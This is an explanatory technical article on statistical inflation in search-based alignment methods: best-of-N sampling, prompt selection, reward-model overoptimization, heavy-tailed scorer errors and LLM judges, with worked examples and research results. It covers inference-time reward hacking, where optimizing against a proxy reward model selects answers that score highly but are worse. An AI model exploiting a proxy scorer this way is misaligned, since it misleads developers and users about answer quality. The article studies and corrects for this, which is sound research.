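# Statistical inflation in reported gains from search-based alignment methods

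## Why the best score in a search overstates quality

Many alignment methods work by search. They produce several candidates, score each one, and keep the one with the highest score. The candidates may be answers to a question, wordings of an instruction, random seeds, training runs or whole training methods. The scorer may be a reward model (a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer), a second language model acting as judge, a set of unit tests or a small benchmark. Every scorer makes errors, and a candidate is more likely to win if the errors favour it. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even if the scorer is right on average about each individual candidate. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse.

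A company that wants its chatbot to give more honest answers might have it draft sixteen answers to each question, rate them all with a reward model, and show the user only the top-rated one. This is best-of-N sampling, with N = 16. It needs no retraining, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls it the default recipe for improving a model's answers at the moment of use. If the company then reports how much higher these answers rate than a typical draft, it is relying on the selection score, the same rating that was used to pick them. If the reward model overrates confident prose, the search will favor confident answers, and part of the reported gain in honesty will come from their confident wording.

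A winner's inflation is its selection score minus its true quality. Researchers cannot observe true quality directly, so they estimate it by held-out rescoring, which means scoring the winner again on items, or with a scorer, not used in the search.

### Three parts of a score

A simple model covers most of the cases in this field:

score = quality + scorer bias + measurement noise

Quality is what the developer wants, expressed in the same units as the score. For an instruction to a model, quality might be the accuracy the model would reach with that instruction over an unlimited supply of questions. Scorer bias is error that the same scorer repeats every time it scores the same candidate, such as the reward model's tendency to score confident prose too highly. Measurement noise is error that changes when someone scores the candidate again on fresh items or samples.

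The mix of noise and bias varies considerably between scorers. A reward model that always gives the same number to the same answer has no measurement noise in this sense, so all of its error is bias. A maths benchmark with a correct answer key has little bias but, if it is short, plenty of noise.

Assume that the three parts are independent and normally distributed across the candidates, with variances q² for quality, b² for scorer bias and e² for noise. The scores then have variance q² + b² + e², and their standard deviation, σ, is its square root. Only differences between candidates matter here, because a judge who marks every candidate two points too high does not change which one wins.

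Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, builds a closely related model for hiring panels, peer review and AI leaderboards. In this model, each evaluator has a fixed bias, and each judgment adds new noise.

The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality, q²/σ². If a judge scores the same candidates twice and the two sets of scores agree closely, that shows that noise is small, but not that their reliability is high, because a bias repeats as consistently as quality does. Arbuzov similarly points out that two panels that share a bias agree more because of it. Isolating the bias requires cases with known answers.

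### How far the winner leads

The largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution has an expected value of κ_N. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ_N as about 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. It reaches about 2.5 at N = 100 and 3.2 at N = 1,000, so each equal increase in κ_N takes many more candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the classical upper bound, √(2 ln N), which is close only when N is large. Hu and Tang note that the bound is 1.67 for N = 4, where κ_N is about 1.03.

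On average, the winner of a search over N candidates scores κ_N × σ above the candidates' mean. If a score is the sum of quality and noise, and the two are independent and normal, each is expected to account for a share of any excess score equal to its share of the variance. For example, if quality supplies 30% of the variance and a candidate scores ten points above average, the best estimate of its quality is three points above average. The same rule holds for the winner because the search selects it using only the scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) state the rule for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where optimisation effort is divided between true reward and noise according to their variances.

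| Part of the winner's lead | Expected size | Same scorer, fresh data | Independent scorer, fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real quality | κ_N × q²/σ | remains | remains |
| Scorer bias | κ_N × b²/σ | remains | disappears |
| Measurement noise | κ_N × e²/σ | disappears | disappears |

The last two columns matter most in practice. Fresh data remove the noise share because the winner's luck on the old items does not carry over to new ones. They do not change the bias share, because the same scorer makes the same mistake about the same candidate. Revealing that share requires scoring the winner with a second instrument whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. For a chatbot with a fixed reward model, scoring the winning answers again with that model removes neither share.

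Two reward models trained on the same preference data may not be independent, because they may overrate the same answers. If their biases have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the second model still repeats nine tenths of the part of the winner's overstatement that comes from the first model's bias. Adding more such scorers to the search has the same limit. Arbuzov calculates that on a leaderboard of 20 equally good models, one judge overstates the winner by 2.09 log-odds units. Using ten judges with uncorrelated biases reduces this to 0.66. If their biases have a correlation of 0.9, ten judges reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more such judges would never reduce it below 0.89.

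The sizes in the table depend on the normal distribution, but the direction of the error does not. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner's score is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, and its quality is at most as high. So the winner's score exceeds its quality by at least as much as the best candidate's score exceeds its own quality. If the scorer is right on average about each candidate, the best candidate's excess averages zero, so the winner's excess averages at least zero.

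The inflation shrinks as the true differences between candidates grow, but more slowly than the literature first reported. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values and a noise of one unit. It reported an average disappointment of 0.22 when the spacing was also one unit. A programming error caused that figure, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced it with 0.54. At this spacing, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, but the estimate is about half a unit too high on average. The uncorrected table still circulates, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

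### Sixteen prompts, worked through

A developer writes sixteen versions of a prompt, the standing instruction that a model reads before each question, and wants to find the most accurate one. Each version is tested on its own set of 100 questions, and the answer key is correct, so scorer bias is zero. Accuracy is around 70%, so the noise in each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Suppose the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points.

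The variances are 9 squared points for quality and 21 for noise, 30 in total, so σ is about 5.5 points. The winner leads the average prompt by 1.77 × 5.5, or about 9.7 points. Reliability is 9/30, or 30%, so about 2.9 of those points reflect quality and 6.8 are noise. If the average prompt scores 70%, the developer will see a winner at nearly 80% but should expect it to score about 73% on new questions.

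Nothing in this example is extreme. A test of 100 questions is not small by the standards of prompt tuning, and three points is a fair spread for rewordings of one instruction. Yet more than two thirds of the apparent lead is inflation. Changing one assumption at a time shows what drives it:

| Sixteen prompts, true spread 3 points | Apparent lead | Real | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own 100 questions each, no scorer bias | 9.7 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
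| Own 1,000 questions each, no scorer bias | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| Same 100 questions for all, no scorer bias | 7.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Own 100 questions each, scorer bias of 3 points | 11.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

With ten times as many questions, the apparent lead shrinks but the real gain grows, because the choice follows quality more closely. A reader who compared only the apparent leads would therefore prefer the experiment with the smaller real gain.

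The last row replaces the answer key with a judge whose bias varies between prompts as much as their quality does. This row has the largest reported lead and the worst choice of prompt. Rescoring the winner on fresh questions with the same judge would cut the lead from 11.0 points to about 5.1, but half of the remaining lead would still be bias.

In the row with shared questions, all sixteen prompts face the same 100 questions, so a lucky draw of easy questions raises every score together and does not affect the ranking. Only the noise that differs between prompts can still mislead the search. Hu and Tang separate this candidate-specific noise from the shared noise and estimate its variance from the question-by-question results. The variance is half the per-question variance of the difference between two candidates, divided by the number of questions. If any two prompts differ in whether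 they get a question right on 20% of the questions (an assumption for this example), the candidate-specific noise has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points instead of 4.6, and reliability rises from 30% to 47%. Smith and Winkler made the more general point that picking the best of several estimates leads to less disappointment when their errors are correlated.

The shared part of the noise, about 3.3 points in this example, moves the accuracy of all sixteen prompts up or down together. It cancels when the developer compares the winner with a baseline on the same questions, but it remains when the developer reports only that the new prompt reaches 78%. It makes that figure uncertain but does not inflate it, because the shared noise is as likely to be negative as positive on a fresh set of questions.

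Hu and Tang also checked the proportional split on real prompts. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and chose the best of each four on a small set of questions. They then compared its lead over the other rewrites on those questions with its lead on questions outside the set. With 16 questions in the selection set, only 1 to 51% of the measured lead remained on the outside questions, depending on the model and the task. The normal model predicted this fraction with a mean error of 0.064 over nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions. Its predictions were too high where a few rewrites were disastrous and the true effects were far from normal.

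### Why more questions do not always help

Using more questions solved the problem in the prompt example, but it doesn't solve it for best-of-N. A best-of-N gain can't be trusted just because it is averaged over thousands of user questions, since best-of-N chooses among responses separately for each question.

A developer choosing among sixteen prompts makes one choice, after averaging each prompt's scores over all the questions, so luck on single questions has mostly cancelled out. In best-of-N, the search makes a separate choice for each question, and each choice favours candidates whose scores err upward. Averaging the winning scores over a thousand questions therefore doesn't remove the inflation. Smith and Winkler make the same point about decisions. Someone who always takes the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, and over many decisions the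 average surprise converges on that expected disappointment.

Suppose that a chatbot drafts sixteen answers to each question and that half the variance in their ratings reflects real differences in quality. The winner's rating is then too high by 0.88 standard deviations on average. Over 1,000 questions, the standard error of that average is about 0.02, so the reported figure would be wrong by more than forty times its stated uncertainty.

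### Inflation and real gain

Search is still useful. In the first version of the example, the developer gets a prompt that is 2.9 points better than the average one, and that gain will hold on new questions. Garrabrant's essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that the option with the highest score is still the best pick when this kind of error is the only problem. The developer should deploy the winning prompt but assume that its score overstates its quality.

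*From Curiosity to Caution* proves that even a perfect chooser gains only κ_N times the spread in quality, which is 5.3 points for the sixteen prompts. The developer's search gained 2.9 points, 2.4 less than that limit. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish this loss, which they call regret, from the overestimate of the chosen option's value. A correction that improves the estimate of the winner's value need not help anyone pick a better winner. In their simulations, choosing by raw scores did well at minimising regret, although the scores were badly biased as estimates.

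The real gain of 2.9 points required scoring 1,600 answers once, whereas best-of-N has to generate and score several answers for every question a user asks. Whether a simpler method with the same budget (a compute-matched baseline) would have done as well is a separate question from inflation. An unbiased measurement may show a true gain that plain repeated sampling would have matched, and a method may beat every baseline even if its reported score is badly inflated.

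Published gains usually compare the winner with the prompt or model from which the search began. Hu and Tang define the overstatement in such a comparison as the gain in selection score minus the gain on held-out data. It equals the winner's inflation minus the starting point's. If nobody chose the starting point for its score, its inflation averages zero, so the overstatement equals the winner's inflation on average. In a single run with few test items, chance error in the starting point's score also affects the overstatement.

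### From oil leases to Goodhart's law

The idea comes from the oil industry. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, engineers at Atlantic Richfield (Thaler 1988), offered an explanation for the disappointing returns they said oil companies earned on offshore leases. Several companies estimate how much oil lies under a tract, and the one with the highest estimate tends to bid most. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes them as saying that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize". This happens even if the industry's estimates are correct on average. AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, credits their article with the first use of the term "winner's curse". Thaler recommends demonstrating the effect by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid falls below the value of the coins, and the winning bid exceeds it.

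Harrison and March (1984) studied a single decision-maker choosing among many options, whereas an auction has many bidders competing for one prize. They called the difference between the chosen option's actual and estimated value "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler named the systematic disappointment the optimizer's curse, and their version is the one that fits search in machine learning. The essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presented the result on the forum LessWrong, using the value of work on AI risk as one of its examples. Both Smith and Winkler and the essay propose pulling high estimates back towards a prior expectation, which is a form of shrinkage.

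Alignment researchers mostly know the effect as a form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it. The regressional mechanism is the simplest form of the model above, in which the metric equals the goal plus normal noise, so selecting for the metric also selects for the noise. They write that this is unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Goodhart Taxonomy* lists the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse as examples of the regressional mechanism and calls it the most benign of the four.

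Under the normal model, the overstatement is benign because the winner's quality keeps rising as N grows, only more slowly than its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true reward rise and then fall as they optimised harder against a reward model, and concluded that either the noise was not of the assumed kind or another mechanism was involved. The distribution of the errors can be enough to cause such a fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normal errors give only a weak form of the law, while errors with a heavier tail than the goal can make the measure and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

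Gui and colleagues analyze this effect in best-of-N when answer quality has an upper limit. If the scorer's errors are normally distributed with equal spread for all answers, a larger N keeps improving the winner. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, the winner's quality eventually falls back to that of a random draft. If the errors are largest for the worst answers, even normal noise can make the winner worse than a random draft. In one simulated failure of this kind, the scorer still had a rank accuracy of 0.83. Checking average accuracy would miss the problem, because at N = 64 about half of winners come from the top 1% of the scorer's ranking. In their tests on real sets of answers, such reversals were rare and occurred only in code generation.

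## Best-of-N answers chosen by a reward model

To build a reward model, developers usually collect pairs of answers to the same question, record which answer people prefer, and train a neural network to give that answer the higher score. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

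Best-of-N draws its drafts independently from an unchanged language model, but users see a different mix of answers from the one the model would give unaided. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times likelier best-of-N makes it than the base model does, then average over the answers that best-of-N returns. The result has a simple form. Rank every possible answer by its score and let u be its percentile, from 0 to 1. A single draft is equally likely to land at any u. The winner of N drafts lands at u with density N × u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 drafts must all fall below it. If no two answers tie, averaging the logarithm of that density gives

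divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the divergence for N = 16 is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. It is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The formula does not depend on how good the reward model is. A scorer that gave each answer a fixed random number would also produce a divergence of 1.84 nats at N = 16, without improving the answers.

### The rise and fall of true reward

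In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this divergence to measure how far a search can go before it does harm. Human ratings cost too much for searches over thousands of answers, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. A proxy then chose among answers from a GPT-3 model, and the gold model rated the winners, which is held-out rescoring with a second scorer.

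As N grew, the winner's proxy score kept rising, while its gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, the researchers found that the gain in gold score over a single draft followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the divergence of the peak. In numbers of samples that is a long way. If the gain peaked at N = 16, it would take about 4,200 drafts per question to lose all of it.

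The researchers chose this curve after seeing searches up to N = 1,000. They then tested it on a search up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and it predicted the gold scores well. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. The researchers attribute the shortfall at small N mainly to dilution by noise, and the β term mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which its scores stop tracking quality. The language model's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from the search than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

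With fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons, proxy reward models of every size barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work found no explicit scaling law for the amount of preference data, and that later research has often taken the reward model as given.

One question from the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10 the proxy's top choice was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At N = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000 it was a description of a pothole, which the gold model rated at 0.55, above the sponge. Few people would agree with that rating. The gold model has its own biases, and a proxy trained on its labels can learn them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn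 that correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real settings, and that their design does not account for any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

The experiment is four years old, and its coefficients describe GPT-3-era reward models, but the same rise and fall has also appeared with newer open models.

### Why the shape of the errors matters

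Gui and colleagues showed that normally distributed errors that are unrelated to quality only reduce the gain from best-of-N, while heavy-tailed errors can eliminate it. Very large normal errors are so rare that an answer with an extreme score almost always has both good quality and a fairly large error. When errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score most likely comes from one enormous error, and the answer is probably of average quality.

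A calculation with two reward models shows how much this matters. In both cases, answer quality has a standard deviation of 1. The first model adds an independent normal error to every score, also with a standard deviation of 1. The second scores answers exactly, except for one in 1,000, where the error is large enough to put that answer's score above every accurately scored one. These rare errors vary so much in size that quality has no effect on which of two such answers scores higher.

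| Samples per question | Winner's average quality, normal errors | Winner's average quality, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 2.60 | 0.02 |

The scorer with rare huge errors ranks 99.9% of random pairs of answers correctly. At N = 100 it picks a much better answer than the other scorer does, but at N = 5,000 its pick is no better than a random answer.

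The selected answer becomes worse than a random draft only if the reward model's large errors fall mostly on bad answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show when this happens for problems with a checkable answer. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one sample to two helps if a correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one. At large N, average scores hardly matter, and the top answer comes from the group whose scores have the longer upper tail.

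More samples therefore help and then hurt when correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers have more widely spread scores. If both groups have normal scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the incorrect answers catch up at roughly

N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 × (σ_w − σ_c)²)]

With a gap of 1 between the means, N* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. So to know how many samples are safe, a developer needs a good estimate of how much more the scores of wrong answers vary than those of correct ones. The gain can reverse even with normal scores, which have no heavy tail, because their spread depends on whether the answer is correct. Yano and colleagues show that heavy-tailed scores do no harm if the correct answers have the heavier tail.

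They also used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher mean scores, but incorrect answers often had larger variance, the pattern that leads to a reversal. Even without a reversal, an imperfect reward model wastes many samples. The failure rate falls exponentially with N under a perfect checker, but only as a power of N under an imperfect reward model with normally distributed scores. A curve showing how often at least one of N drafts is correct is therefore a poor guide to how often best-of-N will select a correct one.

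Their remedy needs no answer key. After each draft, a program fits two normal curves to the scores so far and treats the curve with the higher average as the correct answers. It stops sampling once N passes the estimated N*, but never before 32 drafts. They report results for a reward model with especially frequent reversals. The rule improved accuracy and saved samples where reversals occurred, but did not improve accuracy where more samples kept helping. It depends on correct answers having the higher average score, which may not hold on hard problems.

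### Finding the best number of samples

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point where true reward starts to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising. The paper's main theorem is that true reward changes direction at most once as N grows, so it can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall steadily.

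The theorem as stated covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is correct if the reward model ranks it between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-N is then right 41% of the time at N = 1, 63% at N = 3, 29% at N = 25 and 87% at N = 200, so its accuracy turns twice as it rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold when average true reward, plotted against the reward model's percentile, turns at most once. That is a reasonable assumption for many reward models, but a developer should check it.

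Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses the theorem to choose N. It needs a sample of answers with both a reward-model score and a true score, which might come from a stronger judge that is too expensive for daily use. It converts each reward-model score to a percentile u and looks for the N at which a small increase would neither raise nor lower the average true reward r(u):

∫ r(u) × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

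The developer does this once and then runs best-of-N with the chosen N. If the curve can turn more than once, the equation has several solutions, and it is safer to compare true reward across a grid of N values. Both methods use the calibration answers to search for N, so the developer needs to measure the gain at the chosen N on other questions.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the idea on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the reward model exact except among its highest scores, where a higher score meant a worse answer. They also tuned a softened best-of-N, which picks an answer at random, favouring higher scores. With only the top 5% of scores corrupted, the softened version's true reward was about 10% higher than plain best-of-N's from about N = 50 onwards. They then repeated the gold-and-proxy design with small open models and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning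 reached the peak in true reward where there was one, but where the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best setting gave the proxy's scores no weight.

### Coverage and reward-model error

HedgeTune picks one N for all questions, but the best N differs between questions. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study one question at a time and ask how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal model. Their answer depends on two quantities. One is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's ordinary answers, ε. The other is coverage, C, which compares how often the ideal model and the base model give the ideal model's answers. If the ideal model always gives an answer that the base model produces once in 100 drafts, C is 100. With true reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall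 is at most about

C/N + ε × √N

The first term covers the risk that none of the drafts is good, which shrinks as N grows. The second covers the reward model's errors. Best-of-N can make any answer, including those the reward model overrates most, up to N times as likely as it would be with a single draft, and this can multiply the typical error by up to √N. At N = 100, a typical error of 0.02 could become an average error of 0.2.

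The best compromise sets N in proportion to (C/ε)^(2/3) and leaves a shortfall proportional to (C × ε²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below roughly √(C × ε²), and that best-of-N cannot in general reach that limit. Cutting the reward model's error, ε, to an eighth would cut the limit to an eighth, but would cut the shortfall guaranteed for best-of-N only to a quarter. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, computes a cutoff from the scores of N drafts, then accepts new drafts with a probability proportional to how far their scores exceed it. This limits how much more likely any answer can become and guarantees a minimum quality however many samples the developer adds.

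These are worst-case results. In experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the more complicated method, as Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, and Sriraman attribute the discrepancy to that paper's use of squared error and average true reward. Multiplying every reward-model score by ten greatly changes the squared error but doesn't change which answers best-of-N chooses. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better. They also replace average true reward with the win rate, the share of comparisons that the chosen answer wins against an answer from the base model. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal. It still deteriorates when N is too large, so they add a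 variant that provably does not.

Whether to analyze win rate or average true reward depends on what a developer cares about. Win rate suits a general chatbot compared on style and helpfulness, but it counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one equally, as one loss. The size of the loss matters for rare but serious harms, and Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a good average true reward.

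### Penalising unfamiliar answers

InferenceTimePessimism restrains the whole distribution of answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block apply a penalty to individual answers instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the language model. The predictions are accurate for similar answers and poor for unusual ones, so the prediction error shows how unusual an answer is. The search then picks the answer with the highest value of

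reward-model score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This corrects the scores before the choice. Because the penalty differs between answers, it can change the winner, which shrinking all the scores by the same proportion cannot do.

The experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the OASST reward model, and up to 512 drafts per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

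| Benchmark | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

With 512 drafts, the penalty raises accuracy on GSM8K by almost ten points. A developer could get most of that gain without the penalty by sampling fewer drafts, since the reward model alone reached 79.3% that way. A fairer estimate of the improvement is therefore two or three points. The accuracies at the best N are also slightly inflated for every method, because each is the highest of several measured on the same test questions.

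On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked better alone than with the reward model, whose scores were making the choice worse, even though the researchers had trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The strength of the penalty did not need precise tuning on GSM8K, where accuracy at 512 drafts was 76.0% at a strength of 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. When the predictor learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy at 512 drafts never exceeded 74.9%.

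Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long answer first among 1,000 drafts even though it was wrong and ignored the required format. The penalty on unfamiliar answers moved it to 996th. Preferring familiar answers is useful when they follow instructions, but it could also reject a good, unusual answer.

### Scoring a method with its own reward model

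The studies above rate the winning answers with an answer key or a second reward model. Work on guided decoding, in which a reward model steers the language model as it writes, has not always done so. At each step, *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) considers the ten most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). It adds the language model's score for each token to 1.5 times the reward model's score for the text ending in that token, then keeps the token with the highest total. A 128-token answer is therefore chosen using up to 1,280 reward-model scores, which steer it towards text that this particular model rates highly.

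ARGS raised average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The reward model that steered the text also scored it. The researchers had chosen a weight of 1.5 and ten candidates based on the average reward from the same model on validation prompts. Testing on new prompts removes the inflation from settings that scored well by luck, but not the reward model's bias. This model matched people's preferences on 74.58% of validation pairs, so it could be substantially biased.

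The percentage gain also depends on the zero of the reward scale, which is arbitrary. ARGS had an average reward of 6.87, and its reported percentage gain implies about 5.75 for greedy decoding. Subtracting 5 from every score would not change which answers are chosen, but it would make the same improvement about 150%. A gain in reward is more meaningful in standard deviations of the base model's scores, or as a win rate.

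Khanov and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare answers to 300 prompts. ARGS won or tied 64.33% of the time against greedy decoding, but only 54.33% and 55.33% against two common forms of random sampling. Counting ties as successes inflates these rates. If 9% of comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each win or tie 54.5% of the time. The comparison with random sampling is therefore consistent with no improvement, while the gain over greedy decoding is more convincing.

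A further experiment compared ARGS with two ways of training on preferences. ARGS scored 5.98, reinforcement learning against the reward model scored 5.88, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a reward model, scored 5.65. ARGS and reinforcement learning had optimised the same score that was used to rank the methods, and DPO had not, so its last place is little evidence about the quality of its answers. More reassuringly, ARGS also beat greedy decoding when a smaller reward model guided it and a larger one scored the answers. However, both reward models were trained on the same preference data and could share its biases.

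*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing answers from judging them more deliberately. Its method, AAD, generates answers without a reward model. At each step, it chooses from the tokens that are reasonably likely under a DPO-trained model the one whose probability DPO training raised most. For the best-of-N comparison, a "picker" reward model trained on a tenth of the training data chooses the answer, and an "oracle" reward model, either trained on all the data or obtained from outside, judges the results. The separation is incomplete because the picker and oracle are trained on the same preference datasets, but the oracle will not repeat errors peculiar to the picker.

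They also ran best-of-N using the oracle both to choose answers and to score them, which they acknowledge favours best-of-N. It caught up with AAD at N = 4 on one dataset, but still trailed at N = 50 on two others. AAD's lead on those two therefore holds despite that advantage, at least as measured by the oracle.

People ranked the other methods differently. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the Skywork preference dataset, Berdoz and colleagues report oracle scores, GPT-4 comparisons and 502 human judgments from 40 raters:

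| Method | Oracle score | GPT-4 prefers AAD | People prefer AAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding before DPO | 7.93 | 77% | 71.7% |
| Greedy decoding after DPO | 8.45 | 76% | 58.7% |
| Best-of-2 with the picker | 9.04 | 75% | 73.5% |
| Emulated fine-tuning (a related decoding method) | 10.03 | 73% | 70.8% |
| AAD | 13.71 | – | – |

AAD ranked first on all three measures. Best-of-2 scored higher than greedy decoding from the same DPO-trained model under the oracle, but GPT-4's judgments showed almost no difference between them, and best-of-2 came last of the five methods in the human ratings. The order of the lower places is uncertain because the 502 judgments were spread over at least four pairings. Best-of-2 also drew its two drafts by random sampling, so its low human ratings may be due to the sampling rather than the picker's choices. Adding a random pick from the same two drafts to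 the human study would distinguish between these explanations.

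## Answers chosen by a language-model judge or by incomplete tests

A developer without a reward model can score each draft with a general-purpose language model, say from 0 to 100, and return the one with the highest score. Teams usually test such a judge by measuring how closely its scores correlate with trusted ratings over a large set of answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) shows that a judge can do fairly well on this test and still be bad at picking the best of several answers to the same question.

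The main experiment covers 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people ask anonymous chatbots questions. Each prompt has four answers of similar quality. Two come from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one from the same model under a different system prompt, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. A reference label between 0 and 1 stands in for the true quality of each answer. Landesberg names GPT-5 as the judge. Its scores correlated with the labels at 0.47, but its top-scored answer was the best of the four only 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a random pick.

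Recovery measures how much of the possible gain the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick)

Each term is an average reference label. Suppose the four answers to a prompt have labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74, so any method of choosing can gain at most 0.16. The judge's recovery over the 5,000 prompts was 21.0%, which would be a gain of about 0.03 in this example.

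### Agreement between prompts and within them

Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, but differences between prompts account for 81% of the variance in the labels in these data and 74% of the variance in the marks. All four sources answer some questions well and others poorly. A judge whose marks reflect this will agree with the labels across the whole dataset, even if it can't identify the best of the four answers to a given question.

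Subtracting each prompt's average from its marks and labels removes these shared differences. The remaining correlation, called the within-prompt correlation, was 0.27. The published figures imply that differences between prompts account for about 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47, and differences between answers to the same prompt for only 0.06. Randomly shuffling the judge's four marks within every prompt would still leave an overall correlation of about 0.41.

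How good a judge appears also depends on which answers it is tested on. The dataset includes a deliberately bad fifth answer to each prompt. Including it raises the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge is no better at telling similar answers apart. A developer should therefore test a judge on answers like those the search will produce.

Coding agents show a milder version of the same problem. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined a scorer for patches to real software projects. The scorer rated a correct patch above a wrong one 79% of the time when the comparison mixed patches for different issues, but 75% when both patches addressed the same issue.

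### Why recovery should equal the within-prompt correlation

Rescale the marks and the quality of a prompt's answers so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be their correlation. If both are normal, an answer with mark s has an expected quality of ρ × s, and this holds for the winner too. The top mark among N answers averages κ_N, the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, so the winner's expected quality is ρ × κ_N. A perfect chooser would reach κ_N. Dividing one by the other gives

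recovery = ρ

Drawing more answers increases the gain, but choosing by the judge's score still yields the same fraction, ρ, of the gain from perfect choice. If the score is quality plus independent error, ρ is also the square root of the score's reliability. In the sixteen-prompt example, reliability was 30%, which gives a ρ of about 55%, and the search gained 2.9 of a possible 5.3 points, also about 55%.

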